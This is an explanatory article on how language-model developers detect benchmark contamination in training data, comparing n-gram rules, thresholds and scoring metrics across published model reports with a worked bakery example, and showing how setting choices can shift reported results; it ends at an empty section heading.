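# Can developers' contamination thresholds be gamed, or silently bias reported benchmark results?

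## What a contamination test is and which choices the developer makes

Developers of large language models measure their systems with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. A benchmark item is one question with its reference answer. A model's training corpus is all the data it learns from, both in pre-training, the first and general stage, and in post-training, the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow. Many benchmarks are public, and their items turn up on web pages, in code repositories and in datasets that other people have built from them. Much of the training corpus comes from the same places. Contamination is the presence of benchmark items, or their equivalents, in that corpus.

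Developers test for contamination and publish the result beside their benchmark scores, usually to defend those scores. They also design the test, deciding what counts as a match, how much matching makes an item contaminated, and which items to keep when they score the model again. Most developers keep their training data private, so readers can rarely repeat the test.

### Why a leaked item spoils a score

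A benchmark score is useful because it predicts how a model will do on similar problems. A model that solves 80 of 100 unseen algebra problems will probably solve about four in five of the next hundred like them. If the model has already seen the problems with their answers, it may have recalled some of the 80 solutions, and the score is no longer a reliable basis for that prediction. The score may still be about right, since the model might have solved the same problems unaided, but the score alone can't show whether it would have.

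*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026), which tested four public base models (models straight from pre-training) on 20 benchmarks, shows how much this can affect results. Given a few solved examples and one test question, Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base answered the question and then wrote out other questions from the same test set, word for word, with their answers. It recited 96% of the items in HumanEval, a set of programming problems, this way. Counting every recited item as wrong cut the model's average from 85.17 to 68.55 and moved it from first of the four to last. The lower average is no more accurate as a measure of ability, because it denies credit for leaked items the model could have solved anyway and keeps credit for leaked items it did not recite.

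In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) isolated recall in a controlled experiment. They trained small models, of up to 344 million parameters, on corpora containing between zero and 3,162 copies of the MATH test set, which has 5,000 competition problems. With ten copies or fewer, accuracy stayed near that of the uncontaminated models, but at about 100 copies it rose sharply. When the team reworded the problems, or kept the wording and changed the numbers, accuracy fell back to the uncontaminated level, close to zero. Models this small had no real skill at competition mathematics, so the experiment does not show how recall and skill mix in a large model that has both.

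Developers choose between checkpoints (saved states of a model in training) partly by benchmark score, so contamination can leave them with a worse final model, as *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) notes.

### Before training and after it

In decontamination, the developer searches the corpus for benchmark items and deletes any matches before training. Contamination analysis happens after training and leaves the model unchanged. The developer identifies which benchmark items overlap with the corpus and checks whether the score depends on them.

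OpenAI did both for GPT-3. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) reports that the team searched the training data for any run of 13 words that also occurred in a benchmark, and cut out the run with a 200-character window around it. A bug left the overlaps in long documents such as books, and retraining was too expensive, so the team instead built a "clean" version of each benchmark and compared the scores. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) planned both uses from one search, with a single 13-gram audit to remove flagged items from the evaluation and flagged documents from the training data.

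Decontamination labels training documents and analysis labels benchmark items, so a mistaken match affects them differently. In decontamination, the developer loses training text. OpenAI's team at first removed a whole document after a single match, and lost long books because of overlaps as trivial as one quoted line. In analysis, a mistaken match removes a benchmark item from the set that the developer scores again.

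### One item, step by step

Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs*, supply most of the vocabulary for the analysis. An invented item shows how the steps fit together:

> A bakery sells 48 loaves of bread on Monday and half as many on Tuesday. How many loaves does the bakery sell in total?

The reference answer is 72. Suppose that somebody has retyped the problem on a homework forum, and that the forum page is in the training corpus:

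> The corner bakery sells 48 loaves of bread on Monday and half that number on Tuesday; how many loaves is that altogether? Answer: 72.

This is a real leak, question and answer together, with a few words changed.

The developer first cleans up, or normalises, the text, typically by putting everything in lower case and stripping the punctuation, so that small formatting differences do not hide a match. After this step, the item has 24 words. Clean-up can also create false matches. In one of GPT-3's tests, the model had to remove stray symbols from inside words. The clean-up removed the same symbols, so the measured overlap was high but meaningless.

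Next the developer cuts the item into n-grams, which are runs of *n* consecutive words or tokens. Tokens are the pieces of text that a model reads, and are often shorter than a word. A larger *n* requires a longer exact match. The item's 24 words contain 24 − 8 + 1 = 17 different 8-grams, beginning with "a bakery sells 48 loaves of bread on", and 12 different 13-grams.

The developer then searches the corpus for matches. The longest run that the item shares with the forum post is "bakery sells 48 loaves of bread on monday and half", which is ten words long and contains three of the item's 8-grams but none of its 13-grams. The developer may also set a minimum count, which is the number of times a matching string must occur in the corpus before it counts. A minimum count of 1 keeps the three matches, while a minimum count of 5 removes them unless the passage is in the corpus at least five times.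 When OpenAI filtered GPT-3's training data, it set a maximum instead, ignoring any 13-gram found in more than ten documents because most of those were stock phrases and legal boilerplate.

The matches now yield a contamination score, a number from 0 to 1 for how much of the item the search matched. One common version is the share of the item's words that lie inside a matching n-gram:

*contamination score = matched words ÷ all words = 10 ÷ 24 ≈ 0.42*

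Another version counts n-grams instead of words, which gives 3 ÷ 17 ≈ 0.18 for the same match. A third, which Singh and colleagues introduced, counts only the longest matching run, so that separate matches from unrelated documents are not added together. This example has only one run, so the score is again 0.42. At *n* = 13, every version gives 0.

The threshold is the score above which the developer labels an item contaminated. At a threshold of 0.2, the bakery item is contaminated when scored by share of words but clean when scored by share of n-grams. At *n* = 13, it is clean at any threshold. Decontamination also uses thresholds. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a post-training recipe, samples about 20 eight-word phrases from each benchmark item and drops a training example if it contains at least half of any item's phrases. The forum post contains only three of 17 phrases, so it would stay in the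 data.

Finally, the developer scores the clean subset, the items left after removing those labelled contaminated. The estimated performance gain (EPG) is the score on the whole benchmark minus the score on the clean subset. A large positive EPG suggests that contamination raised the published score, and developers usually take an EPG near zero as reassurance that it did not.

### Two ways of being wrong

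At *n* = 13 the test has labelled a leaked item clean. That is a false negative. For the opposite error, replace the forum post with a line from a local newspaper:

> Since the flood, the village bakery sells 48 loaves of bread on Monday and closes for the rest of the week.

The newspaper passage shares nine consecutive words with the item, for a score of 9 ÷ 24 ≈ 0.38. At *n* = 8 and a threshold of 0.2, the test labels the item contaminated. This is a false positive, because the passage contains neither the question nor the answer and so gave the model no advantage. At *n* = 13, the test clears both the newspaper passage and the forum post. At *n* = 8, a threshold of 0.4 would classify both correctly, but one more consecutive matching word would raise the newspaper passage's score to 0.42, above the threshold.

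Both errors occur in practice. OpenAI's search flagged more than 90% of the items in three reading-comprehension benchmarks, but in every overlap the team inspected, the training data contained the source passage without the questions and answers. Singh and colleagues found maths problems flagged for fragments like "a mosaic with chips of". In *Investigating Data Contamination for Pre-training Language Models*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2024) argue that definitions based on n-grams are prone to both errors, since unrelated texts share phrases and a simple paraphrase shares few with the original. Similarity scores can also wrongly flag problems in reinforcement-learning data, where many repeat one template with new numbers. In *What Should We Remove?* (2026), most of the removals sampled at a permissive similarity threshold were not contamination.

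Developers tend to explain their settings in terms of false positives. *Tmax* (2026), on agents that work in a computer terminal, prefers 13 tokens because a larger *n* gives "fewer spurious matches". *K2-Horizon* (2026), on a family of open models, raised its tool's default for questions from 5 tokens to 8 to require a longer overlap for a match. These reasons are sensible, but they don't address the forum post.

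Whether a match is a false positive may depend on the model as well as the text. One problem in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, involves 57 cars and 73 motorcycles. The closest match that Singh and colleagues found in the corpus was the fragment "cars and 73 motorcycles". The two larger Llama models in their study solved the problem and the two smaller ones did not. The researchers think a match like this is unlikely to be a false positive for the larger models. But larger models are also better at arithmetic, and one problem is not enough to tell whether they succeeded because they had seen the fragment or because of their greater skill.

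### What the developer decides

One choice the developer makes before matching any text is which part of a test item to look for. *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models* (Palavalli, Bertsch and Gormley, 2024) defines contamination as leaked information about the correct answer, so a test question that appears in the corpus without its answer generally does not qualify. Jiang and colleagues do count it, and they measured the difference by training small GPT-2 models from scratch. On SQuAD, a reading-comprehension benchmark, the uncontaminated model scored 9.07, a model that had seen the test texts scored 9.78, and a model that had also seen the questions and answers scored 11.45. On a sentiment benchmark, the order of the last two was reversed. Leaked answers therefore often matter more, but test text alone can also change a score.

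A contamination test can miss the answer even when the answer is part of the text it searches for. For multiple-choice benchmarks, Singh and colleagues join the correct option to the question before searching. With its answer added, the bakery item has 25 words, of which the forum post still matches ten. The score drops from 0.42 to 0.40 even though the post contains the answer, because a lone "72" cannot form an 8-gram. *K2-Horizon* handles this by splitting each item into question, answer and passage, so that a document containing only the question scores lower than one containing the whole item.

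Developers also choose early on which training stages to search. Cheng, Chang and Wu (2025), in *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models*, distinguish leaks in pre-training, in fine-tuning and after deployment, when people's conversations with a model can expose test items. A search of web text alone covers only pre-training leaks. The *K2-Horizon* team searched all its training data and found the highest rate of matching documents, though still only 0.026%, in its fine-tuning data for reasoning. A search confined to pre-training data would have missed those matches. Developers can also use different methods for different stages. *IronLLM* (2026) searches pre-training data with n-grams and fine-tuning data with embeddings, which represent texts as numbers so that texts with similar meanings are close together.

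The result of a contamination test can also depend on the stage at which the developer scores the model. In experiments with deliberate leaks, *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* (2026) found that the advantage from a leak almost vanished as pre-training continued on fresh data, but post-training then revived it and inflated scores by up to 4 points. A developer who compared scores only on the base model could honestly report no effect.

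Developers also choose which benchmarks to decontaminate against. The *K2-Horizon* team scanned its data against 208 benchmarks but removed matches only for the 18 on which it reports results. This protects the team's own reported scores, but if someone later runs the models on one of the other benchmarks, any matches for it will still have been in the data.

These choices are the test's settings. The table lists each setting and its effect on the retyped bakery problem, with *n* = 8 unless otherwise noted.

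| Choice | Options | Effect on the bakery item |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks covered | All known ones, or only those reported | No test at all if its benchmark is left out |
| Training stages searched | Pre-training, post-training or both | Missed if the forum post is in the unsearched stage |
| Part of the item matched | Question, answer, passage or a combination | 0.42 for the question, 0.40 with the answer joined on |
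| Text clean-up | None, or lower case without punctuation | No difference here |
| Unit and length of the n-gram | Words or tokens; often 8 or 13 | Three matches at 8 words, none at 13 |
| Minimum count | 1 or higher | Missed at 2 or higher if the post occurs once |
| Contamination score | Share of words, share of n-grams, longest run | 0.42, 0.18 or 0.42 |
| Threshold | Any value from 0 to 1 | Contaminated at 0.2 by share of words, clean at 0.5 |
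| Model scored again | Base model or post-trained model | Can change the EPG, not the label |

None of these choices has a standard value, and changing one can alter the conclusion. *HRM-Text* (2026), a report on two small language models, ran its analysis at *n* = 13 and again at *n* = 20. For the larger model, the effect on the reading-comprehension benchmark DROP was statistically significant at 13 but not at 20. The developers published both results. If they had run only the second analysis, they would have reported in good faith that no benchmark showed an effect. A developer who ran both could have made the same claim by leaving out the first.

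## How model reports define a match

There is no standard definition of a match, so each developer has written its own. *DataComp-LM* (2024), a study of how to build training sets, explains that a general rule is hard to write because the idea of contamination is partly subjective and benchmarks come in many formats.

Two leaked copies of the bakery problem help to compare these rules. The first is the retyped forum post, whose longest shared run is ten words. For the second, suppose a worksheet site copied the whole problem and its answer but changed "Monday" to "Saturday". That copy keeps 23 of the item's 24 words in order, in runs of eight and 15 words.

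### GPT-3: one shared string

In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, OpenAI called a benchmark item "dirty" if it shared even one run of *N* words with any training document. For each benchmark, OpenAI set *N* to the 5th percentile of item length, which about 95% of items reach or exceed, with a minimum of 8 to limit chance matches and a maximum of 13 to save computation. Only artificial word puzzles had an *N* below 8.

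An item's label therefore depends on the other items in its benchmark. If the bakery problem belonged to a set whose 5th-percentile length was nine words, *N* would be 9 and the forum post would make the problem dirty. In a set of longer problems, *N* would be 13 and the problem would be clean despite the post. The "Saturday" copy would make it dirty in either set.

OpenAI exempted very common strings only when filtering the training data. In the later analysis, an item could still be marked dirty because of a stock phrase found in thousands of documents. OpenAI accepted such false positives because it wanted a clean subset it could trust.

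Google used nearly the same rule in *GLaM* (2021). *N* again varied by dataset, and any collision made an item dirty. Only 1.84% of DROP was clean by that standard.

### PaLM and Llama: how much of the item matches

For PaLM, its 2022 model, Google identified contamination by the share of an item's n-grams that matched the training data, rather than by a single match. According to *Llama 2* (2023), an item counted as contaminated if 70% of its 8-grams appeared at least once in the training data. An overview table by Singh and colleagues gives the n-gram length as 13 tokens, but 8 is probably right because *Llama 2* describes the rule in order to improve on it.

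This rule is stricter than it looks, because one changed word breaks every 8-gram that contains it. Changing "Monday" in the bakery item breaks eight of its seventeen 8-grams. The remaining nine are 53% of the total, so the rule labels the item clean even though the copy differs by only one word. Small changes affect long items much less. In a 200-word item, the same edit would break eight of 193 8-grams.

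For Llama 2, Meta matched text by tokens, using each item as the model would see it, including the prompt's formatting. A token was contaminated if it was in a run of more than ten tokens that also occurred in the training data. The run in the item and the run in the training data could differ in up to four places, but not in the first ten tokens or at the end. The item's contamination score was the share of its tokens that were contaminated.

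Allowing mismatches raises the forum post's score. If each word counts as one token and punctuation is ignored, an exact match stops at "half" after ten words, which is too short to count, so the post scores 0. With mismatches allowed, the match continues past two changed words through "on Tuesday how many loaves", for a total of 17 words. The post then scores 0.71, or 0.63 if the changed words do not count, which Meta does not specify.

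Meta then sorted the items into four overlapping groups. Items scoring below 20% were "clean" and the rest "not clean", while items scoring 80% or more were "dirty" and the rest "not dirty". Meta counted a benchmark as affected by contamination only if all four groups' scores differed significantly from what random samples of the same size would give. It repeated the analysis with minimum match lengths of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 tokens and, for each affected benchmark, published the result at the greatest length that still showed an effect. Only HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion, and the humanities part of MMLU, a broad knowledge test, met the standard directly. The humanities questions also slightly raised the larger model's overall MMLU score. Meta left out the figures for all other benchmarks.

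A year later, in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta stopped allowing mismatches and returned to 8-grams. It scored each item by the share of its tokens that lie inside any 8-gram found in the pre-training corpus. Following a proposal by Singh and colleagues, Meta chose a separate threshold for each benchmark, the one that gave the largest statistically significant estimated performance gain from contamination across three model sizes. A developer who wanted to look good would be unlikely to choose this rule, because it picks the threshold at which contamination appears to help most. But Meta published only the share of items above each threshold, not the thresholds themselves.

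The "Saturday" copy scores 0.53 under PaLM's rule, 0.63 under Llama 2's and 0.96 under Llama 3's, even though all three rules compare the same two texts.

For Llama 3's post-training data, Meta used a much cruder test, an exact match with the benchmark's prompts. Both bakery leaks would pass it.

### GPT-4: three random strings

OpenAI's method for GPT-4 required less computation. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI removed all spaces and symbols from the benchmark items and the training data, then picked three random 50-character strings from each item, or used the whole item if it was shorter. It counted the item as contaminated if any of these strings appeared in a training document. The strings came from the question and any accompanying text, but not the answer, and in some cases not the multiple-choice options. OpenAI did not check the data used for reinforcement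 learning from human feedback because it thought such a small dataset was unlikely to contain any particular question.

Without spaces, the bakery item has 94 characters, and the run it shares with the forum post has 41. No 50-character string can match, so this rule never finds the leak. If OpenAI had kept the spaces, the shared run would have been exactly 50 characters, and the rule could have found it.

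For a partial match, the label depends on luck. Let *f* be the share of an item's possible 50-character strings that occur in the corpus. One random draw misses with probability 1 − *f*, and three independent draws all miss with probability

*P*(labelled clean) = (1 − *f*)³

At *f* = 0.2, the chance of a miss is 0.8³ = 0.512, so the rule misses the item 51% of the time. That chance falls to 12.5% at *f* = 0.5 and to less than 1% at *f* = 0.8. The rule therefore reliably detects items copied whole but is weak at detecting those copied in part or edited. In the "Saturday" copy, 13 of the 45 possible strings match, so *f* ≈ 0.29 and the chance of a miss is 36%.

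Random draws also make the result hard to repeat. If two teams apply the rule to the same item and corpus at *f* = 0.2, they will agree on the label only about half the time. Over a large benchmark, the number of items labeled contaminated is fairly stable. With 1,000 items that all have *f* = 0.2, nearly every run would label between 455 and 520 of them contaminated. But each run would label different items, leaving a different clean subset to re-score. Readers can't reproduce that subset if the developer publishes the rule without the strings it drew.

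A developer can avoid the randomness by checking every string. *Infini-gram mini* (2025), on a search index for very large corpora, checks the 50-character string starting at each word, which measures *f* almost directly. It uses Llama 2's cut-offs, calling an item clean below 20%, suspicious from 20% and dirty from 80%, so an item at exactly 20% is always suspicious. Later developers have used GPT-4's rule despite its randomness. *SciLitLLM* (2024), on a model for reading scientific papers, checks three random strings per item and concludes that contamination had little effect on the model's performance.

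### From labelling items to removing documents

Most of the procedures that developers have published since 2025 are for decontamination. Developers use them to choose which training documents to delete. Many of the reports give no contamination rate for the benchmarks.

In the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, a document published with the model, Anthropic lists three filters. The first removes documents that contain at least five exact question-and-answer pairs from the benchmarks Anthropic reports. The second, for longer items, breaks documents and benchmarks into runs of 20 tokens and removes any document whose overlap with a benchmark exceeds 40%. Anthropic does not say whether this means 40% of the document's runs or of the benchmark's. The third looks for canary strings, unusual sequences of characters that some benchmark makers include so that developers can find and exclude their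 material.

A page with four exact pairs, or any page that reproduces a single question, would pass the first filter. Both bakery leaks would pass all three filters, since neither shares a run of 20 words with the item or contains a canary.

Anthropic also searched the data by hand and found that leaks had survived its filters. The card reproduces Claude's answer to a problem from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. The model made a mistake near the end, arrived at the sum 27,903 + 32,768, and wrote that it equals 237. The sum is 60,671, but 237 is the correct answer to the competition problem. Anthropic took this as a sign of memorisation and found reworded AIME questions, official solutions and model-written answers still in the corpus. It published no contamination rate for any benchmark, stating only that levels were low for many of them. According to the third-party summary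 *Benchmark Contamination*, Anthropic also checked whether the later Claude Mythos Preview's answers on the programming benchmark SWE-bench looked memorised.

Google gives less detail. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) lists n-gram matching, semantic similarity and "model based decontamination procedures", but its description gives no *n*, similarity cut-off or removal count, so nobody could repeat the test or work out which of the bakery copies it would find. Google also reports scores on private benchmarks such as HiddenMath, which are less likely to have leaked.

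Developers of open models tend to publish more. *Olmo 3* (2025) defines contamination more narrowly than GPT-3 did. It counts a training text as contaminated only if the text derives directly from a benchmark item, so an encyclopedia article that a benchmark writer used as a source does not qualify. The team's tool samples n-grams at intervals and matches question, answer and passage separately. The team ran it mainly on data for mid-training, the stage between pre-training and post-training. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) still found many semantic duplicates in the Olmo 3 corpus.

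*K2-Horizon* likewise warns that its 8-token search does not find paraphrases or translations. *Rufus-Air* checks evenly spaced phrases in every turn of a conversation, including tool output. Like GPT-4's random draws, this sampling saves computation, but it gives the same result every time. *Rufus-Air* adds that its filters "cannot rule out all leakage".

Several teams use a loose search to find candidates and a stricter test to confirm them. *MeditronFO* (2026), which describes a medical model, flags any training sample that shares one 8-gram with a benchmark prompt. It then aligns the two texts token by token to discard chance overlaps, and logs each removed sample with the item it matched. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* finds candidates by n-grams and embeddings, then uses a language model to judge each one. NVIDIA checked its post-training data against 30 benchmarks and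 removed 20,671 samples. A language-model judge could recognise the forum post as a leak, but its decisions depend on the model and its instructions, so an outsider would need both to repeat the test.

*What Carries Forward?* (2026) measured how much developers disclose about the pre-training of 41 model releases. None received credit for reporting the overlap between training and test data. The study gave credit only for figures on every evaluation, so Llama 3.1 failed even though Meta had published its method and the results for many benchmarks.

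### The published rules side by side

The last two columns of the table apply each rule to the bakery problem, counting each word as one token. "Missed" means the rule labels the item clean or leaves the copy in the training data. A dash means the result depends on more than the steps shown.

| Model or report | Data searched | Rule | Forum post | "Saturday" copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* | Pre-training | Any shared run of *N* words, with *N* from 8 to 13 | Found if *N* is 10 or less | Found |
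| PaLM, according to *Llama 2* | Pre-training | At least 70% of the item's 8-grams | Missed (0.18) | Missed (0.53) |
| *GPT-4 Technical Report* | Pre-training | Any of three random 50-character strings | Missed | Found 64% of the time |
| *Llama 2* | Pre-training | Share of tokens in runs longer than 10, with up to four mismatches; cut-offs at 20% and 80% | Not clean, not dirty (0.63 or 0.71) | Not clean, not dirty (0.63) |
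| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | Pre-training | Share of tokens in matching 8-grams; threshold differs by benchmark | Depends on threshold (0.42) | Depends on threshold (0.96) |
| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | Post-training | Exact match with the prompt | Missed | Missed |
| *Gemini 2.5* | Pre- and post-training | N-grams, semantic similarity and a model; no settings given | — | — |
| Claude Opus 4.5, by Anthropic | Training corpus | Five exact question-and-answer pairs, over 40% overlap in 20-grams, or a canary string | Missed | Missed |
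| *Olmo 3* | Mainly mid-training | Sampled n-grams; question, answer and passage matched separately | — | — |
| *MeditronFO* | Fine-tuning | Any shared 8-gram, then token alignment | Candidate | Candidate |
| *Rufus-Air* | Fine-tuning | At least half of about 20 eight-word phrases | Missed (0.18) | Found (0.53) |
| *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* | Post-training | N-gram or embedding candidates, confirmed by a language model | — | — |
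| *K2-Horizon* | All stages | 8-token n-grams; question, answer and passage matched separately | — | — |

### Why contamination percentages cannot be compared

OpenAI reported that about 1% of GSM8K was contaminated for GPT-4, while Meta reported 41% for Llama 3. For DROP, the reported rates are 93% for GPT-3, 98% for GLaM and about 21% for GPT-4, and Meta gives none for Llama 3. Some of these differences may be real, since the models had different training data. But the rules for what counts as a match also differ, and the reports give no way to separate the two causes. Jiang and colleagues found very different contamination rates when they applied the PaLM and Llama 2 definitions to the same data. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (2025) likewise gives four different sets of rates for a cybersecurity model's training data, one from each of four detection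 methods.

Even percentages from a single report may not be comparable. *N* varied by benchmark for GPT-3, as did the minimum match length for Llama 2 and the threshold for Llama 3. Meta reports 0% for SQuAD in its Llama 3 analysis, whereas OpenAI labelled 94% of SQuAD's second version dirty for GPT-3. Meta says it found a lot of overlap on SQuAD at low thresholds, but no gain in performance. Because Meta chose thresholds by gain, the 0% does not mean that the benchmark's text was absent from the corpus. A missing percentage does not imply little overlap either. Meta gave none for MMLU and several other benchmarks, in some cases because the 8-gram scores were so high that it could not form a useful clean subset.

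A larger corpus also contains more ordinary phrases that match benchmark items by chance. *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (Google, 2021) used GPT-3's method on a corpus almost five times as large and warned that it might therefore have more false positives. For GPT-3 itself, OpenAI compared the benchmarks with its full collection, although the model trained on only 40% of the filtered documents from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, so an item could be marked dirty because of a page the model was not trained on.

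Reports also measure contamination in different units. For GPT-2, OpenAI reported that an average of 3.2% of a test set's 8-grams occurred in the training data, according to *A Comprehensive Survey of Contamination Detection Methods in Large Language Models* (2024). The figures for GPT-3 and GPT-4 are percentages of benchmark items, while the 0.026% that the K2-Horizon team found in its reasoning data is a percentage of training documents. If one web page among ten million contained an entire benchmark, 100% of the items would be contaminated but only 0.00001% of the documents.

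A low percentage may also result from earlier filtering. A developer who deletes every document that matches a rule, and then measures contamination with the same rule, will find none, even if the rule missed the forum post and left it in the corpus. A fair comparison would require applying one rule, with the same settings and unit of counting, to each developer's final training data.

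## How n-gram length, minimum counts and thresholds change the result

Singh and colleagues varied only the contamination test's settings and kept the models and training data fixed, so any change in the result came from the settings. They used the four sizes of Llama 1 (7 to 65 billion parameters), which Meta released in 2023, and three sizes of Pythia (1.4 to 12 billion), an open model family trained on a public corpus, the Pile. The 13 benchmarks covered common sense, general knowledge, mathematics and programming.

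### Four ways to score the same matches

The team compared four contamination metrics. *Token-match* is the share of tokens that match, and *n-gram-match*, used for PaLM, is the share of n-grams that match. *Token-extend*, used for Llama 2, is the share of tokens in matches that can include mismatches. The team's own metric, *longest-match*, also allows mismatches but counts only the longest run.

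The bakery problem shows how much the choice can matter. Suppose the corpus contains the newspaper line, which shares nine words with the problem, and a school workbook with a different bakery problem. The workbook problem has different numbers but also ends "How many loaves does the bakery sell in total?", which adds nine more matching words. Neither text leaks the item. The table compares them with the forum post, which does leak it, using 8-grams and counting each word as a token.

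| Corpus contains | Token-match | N-gram-match | Longest-match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum post (a leak) | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Newspaper line and workbook (no leak) | 0.75 | 0.24 | 0.38 |

Under token-match and n-gram-match, the harmless texts score higher than the leak, so any threshold low enough to flag the leak also flags them. Under longest-match, a threshold of 0.4 separates the leak from the harmless texts.

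### From a score to an effect

Nobody had labelled which items had really leaked, so the team judged each metric by its effect on benchmark results. At every threshold it calculated the estimated performance gain (EPG) and divided it by a standard error to get a z-score:

*z* = EPG ÷ (*σ* ÷ √*N*)

Here *σ* is the standard deviation of item scores across the whole benchmark, and *N* is the number of clean items. For each model and benchmark, the team chose the threshold with the highest *z*.

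Suppose a model solves 700 of 1,000 items, so *σ* = √(0.7 × 0.3) ≈ 0.46. A threshold flags 100 items, of which the model solved 90. The model's score on the clean subset is then 610 out of 900, or 67.8%, and the EPG is 70 − 67.8 = 2.2 points. The standard error is 0.46 ÷ √900, or about 1.5 points, so *z* is about 1.5. This is below the usual significance cutoff of about 2, even though the model did 22 points better on the flagged items than on the others.

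The formula is this cautious because it treats the clean subset as a fresh sample, although it makes up nine-tenths of the benchmark it is compared with. Comparing the 100 flagged items directly with the 900 clean ones gives a *z* of about 4.6. A developer who flags few items can therefore report "no significant gain" despite a large difference between flagged and clean items. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot detect contamination when either the flagged or the clean set is very small.

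The team also plotted EPG against the share of the benchmark flagged, with one point for each threshold. Lowering the threshold flags more items, which moves right along the curve. The team reads the newly flagged items as true positives if the curve rises, since the model then does better on them than on those still labelled clean, and as false positives if it falls. The plots guard against relying too much on a single point. On MATH, for example, the z-scores show a significant gain for the 7-billion-parameter Llama but not for the 13-billion one, although their curves are very similar.

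With each metric at its best settings, longest-match detected a significant gain in 54 of the 91 model-benchmark pairs, compared with 37 for n-gram-match, 36 for token-match and 33 for token-extend. Eleven of the 54 were on GSM8K, MATH and the programming benchmark MBPP, where the other metrics detected no significant gains.

Longest-match did worse on HellaSwag and PIQA, a benchmark about everyday physical tasks. For these two, the team took the answer the model gave the highest probability, so several short familiar phrases in the correct answer could each raise that answer's probability. Longest-match counts only the longest of these phrases. The team doubts that such phrases should count as contamination and suggests that they may instead reveal a weakness in choosing answers by probability.

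### Longer n-grams miss more

For Llama 1 65B on PIQA, 67.9% of items have at least one match at *n* = 8, but only 33.8% do at *n* = 10, so adding two tokens halves the number of items that any threshold can flag. By Singh and colleagues' measure, estimated performance gain (EPG), contamination in the items that dropped out had raised the model's score. The largest EPG at *n* = 10 or more was about 4 points, while the best metric for PIQA, with *n* = 8, gave at least 10. They saw the same pattern on nearly every benchmark and concluded that values of *n* above 8 add false negatives.

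Jiang and colleagues found a similar drop for training documents. The share of documents that had at least one n-gram in common with a set of news articles used to test summarisation fell from 3.48% at *n* = 9 to 1.32% at *n* = 10 and 0.54% at *n* = 11.

These results weaken the case for 13-grams, which several developers chose in order to avoid spurious matches. They don't show that 8 is the ideal length, because the team didn't try any *n* below 8. Shorter n-grams can work if the test gives common phrases less weight. For example, the *IronLLM* team searches for 5-grams but weights them by rarity, so "how many loaves" would count for less than an unusual name.

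### Minimum counts and mismatches

The reason to set a minimum count is that a model is less likely to learn from a string that occurs once in a trillion tokens than from one that occurs a hundred times. Singh and colleagues tried minimums of 1, 5, 10, 20 and 100 with n-gram-match. Raising the minimum either changed nothing or stopped flagging items on which the models did better than average, so they recommend counting every match.

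This seems to conflict with the controlled experiment by Schaeffer and colleagues, in which ten copies of a test set barely changed the scores of small models. Larger models may learn more from a single copy, or a string that occurs only once may have reworded copies elsewhere that the search can't detect. The extra items may also have been easier to begin with.

Other developers set a maximum count, as OpenAI did when it filtered GPT-3's training data. *MultiSynt/MT* (2026), a collection of translated training data, removes a document only if its matching n-grams occur fewer than ten times in the corpus. A benchmark item that a dozen websites had copied would therefore stay in the training data.

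Allowing mismatches made little difference overall. Raising the allowance from zero to five mismatches changed some items' contamination scores a lot, by as much as 0.54 on MATH, but the average change was no more than 0.06 on any benchmark. The ranking of items by contamination barely changed, with rank correlations between 0.978 and 0.997. The allowance covers only substituted tokens, so one inserted or deleted word still ends the match.

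The finding depends on the team having picked a new threshold for each setting, which meant that only the order of the items mattered. If a developer kept the cut-off fixed, changing the setting would change some labels. Under Llama 2's rule, for example, the forum post is below the 20% cut-off when no mismatches are allowed and well above it when they are.

### Why one threshold does not suit every benchmark

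The table gives the thresholds with the highest z-scores for a selection of benchmarks, each with its best metric.

| Benchmark | Llama 1 | Pythia |
|---|---|---|
| BIG-Bench Hard | 0.05–0.06 | 0.04–0.06 |
| MMLU | 0.08–0.09 | 0.09–0.12 |
| GSM8K | 0.10–0.12 | No significant gain |
| PIQA | 0.13 | 0.11–0.16 |
| TriviaQA | 0.13–0.23 | 0.33–0.35 |
| HellaSwag | 0.24–0.26 | 0.17–0.20 |
| Natural Questions | 0.40 (one model) | 0.35 (one model) |

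A threshold of 0.2 would miss many of the MMLU items that seemed to help the models. On Natural Questions, the same threshold would flag items that made no measurable difference.

Item length probably explains part of the variation. At *n* = 8, the lowest possible token-match score above zero is 8 divided by the item's length, which is 0.40 for a 20-token question and 0.05 for a 160-token one. A threshold of 0.2 therefore flags the short question after any match, but flags the long one only if at least 33 tokens match.

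*Latxa* (Etxaniz, Sainz and colleagues, 2024), a report on a family of Basque language models, does not set a fixed *n* because three-quarters of the questions in one of its language exams have six words or fewer, and an 8-word search could not match any of them. It instead reports the share of items matched at several lengths. For a set of public-service exams, the share was 13.6% at six words, 7.1% at nine and 0.1% at 15. A manual check found no leaked answers. Many of the exam questions name laws and public offices that ordinary web pages also mention, so a nine-word match need not mean that an answer leaked. *Olmo 3* adjusts for length by requiring stronger matches for shorter texts.

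Even with everything else fixed, a small change in the threshold can have a large effect. Jiang and colleagues applied Llama 2's definition to SQuAD with *n* = 6. It flagged 76% of their training documents at a threshold of 70%, but 43% at 80%. *QCBench* (2025), a set of 350 quantitative chemistry problems, kept *n* at 8 and raised the cut-off for approximate matches from 0.5 to 0.9. The number of suspected items fell from 26 to 13.

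### The 20% and 80% bands in practice

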